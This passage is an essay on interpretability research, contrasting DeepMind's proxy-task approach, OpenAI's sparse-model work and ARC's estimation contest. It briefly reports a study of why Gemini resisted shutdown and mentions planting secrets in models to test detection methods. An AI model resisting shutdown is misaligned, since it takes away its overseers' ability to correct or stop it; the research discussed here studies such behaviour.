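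Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer models. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a proxy task for measuring progress, and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve internals. The study of why Gemini resisted shutdown had already taken this approach and needed only changes to the prompt. The team's results with probes are the strongest argument for the policy, because the autoencoders would have looked quite good without a simple method to compare against. However, a proxy task needs a known answer, which limits what it can show. Finding planted secrets, for example, shows only that a method can find the kinds of secrets researchers know how to plant.

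Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, defended full understanding in the same month. He argued that a method chosen because it fixes today's failures may not work on failures nobody has foreseen, while someone who understands the mechanism can predict new ones. The bracket circuit is a small example, since it let researchers predict a model's mistakes. AlgZoo is the best evidence that Gao's goal is distant. The bracket circuit and AlgZoo results are compatible because OpenAI trained its sparse models to be readable and traced one narrow behaviour at a time, while ARC asked for a complete account of a network trained only to do its task.

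ARC agrees with Gao about how complete an explanation should be, but not about whether people must be able to understand it. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, since only an algorithm would have to be able to use the result. This answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about compression, but it doesn't let people know for themselves why a model did something, which many want from an explanation.

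Judging research by scores risks rewarding methods that improve the score without improving understanding. In ARC's contest, for example, one contestant found that taking a mechanistic method that tracks only means and covariances and multiplying its averages by 0.9921 cuts the squared error to about a third. At 32 layers, the adjusted method does as well as ARC's third-order method with a five-hundredth of the computation, but nobody can derive the number 0.9921. The multiplication helps a lot on the leaderboard but explains nothing about the networks, and the only way to find out whether the number holds for networks of another shape is to try it.

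Trying to improve a score can also help researchers understand a network. The Alignment Research Center proposed its basic method in 2022, but says it found the details needed to beat sampling only after making that its target. With a vaguer goal, it could have overlooked them. For instance, it found that the errors come mainly from terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, and that these terms have to be handled separately.

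By 2026 the two sides agreed more about how to measure progress than about what to aim for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose goals are among the most ambitious in the field, wrote when it announced the contest that people should ultimately use whichever methods perform best. Nanda's team would presumably agree. ARC is betting that the best methods for the rarest and most dangerous behaviours will be mechanistic, but it has not yet shown this for a trained network of any useful size.
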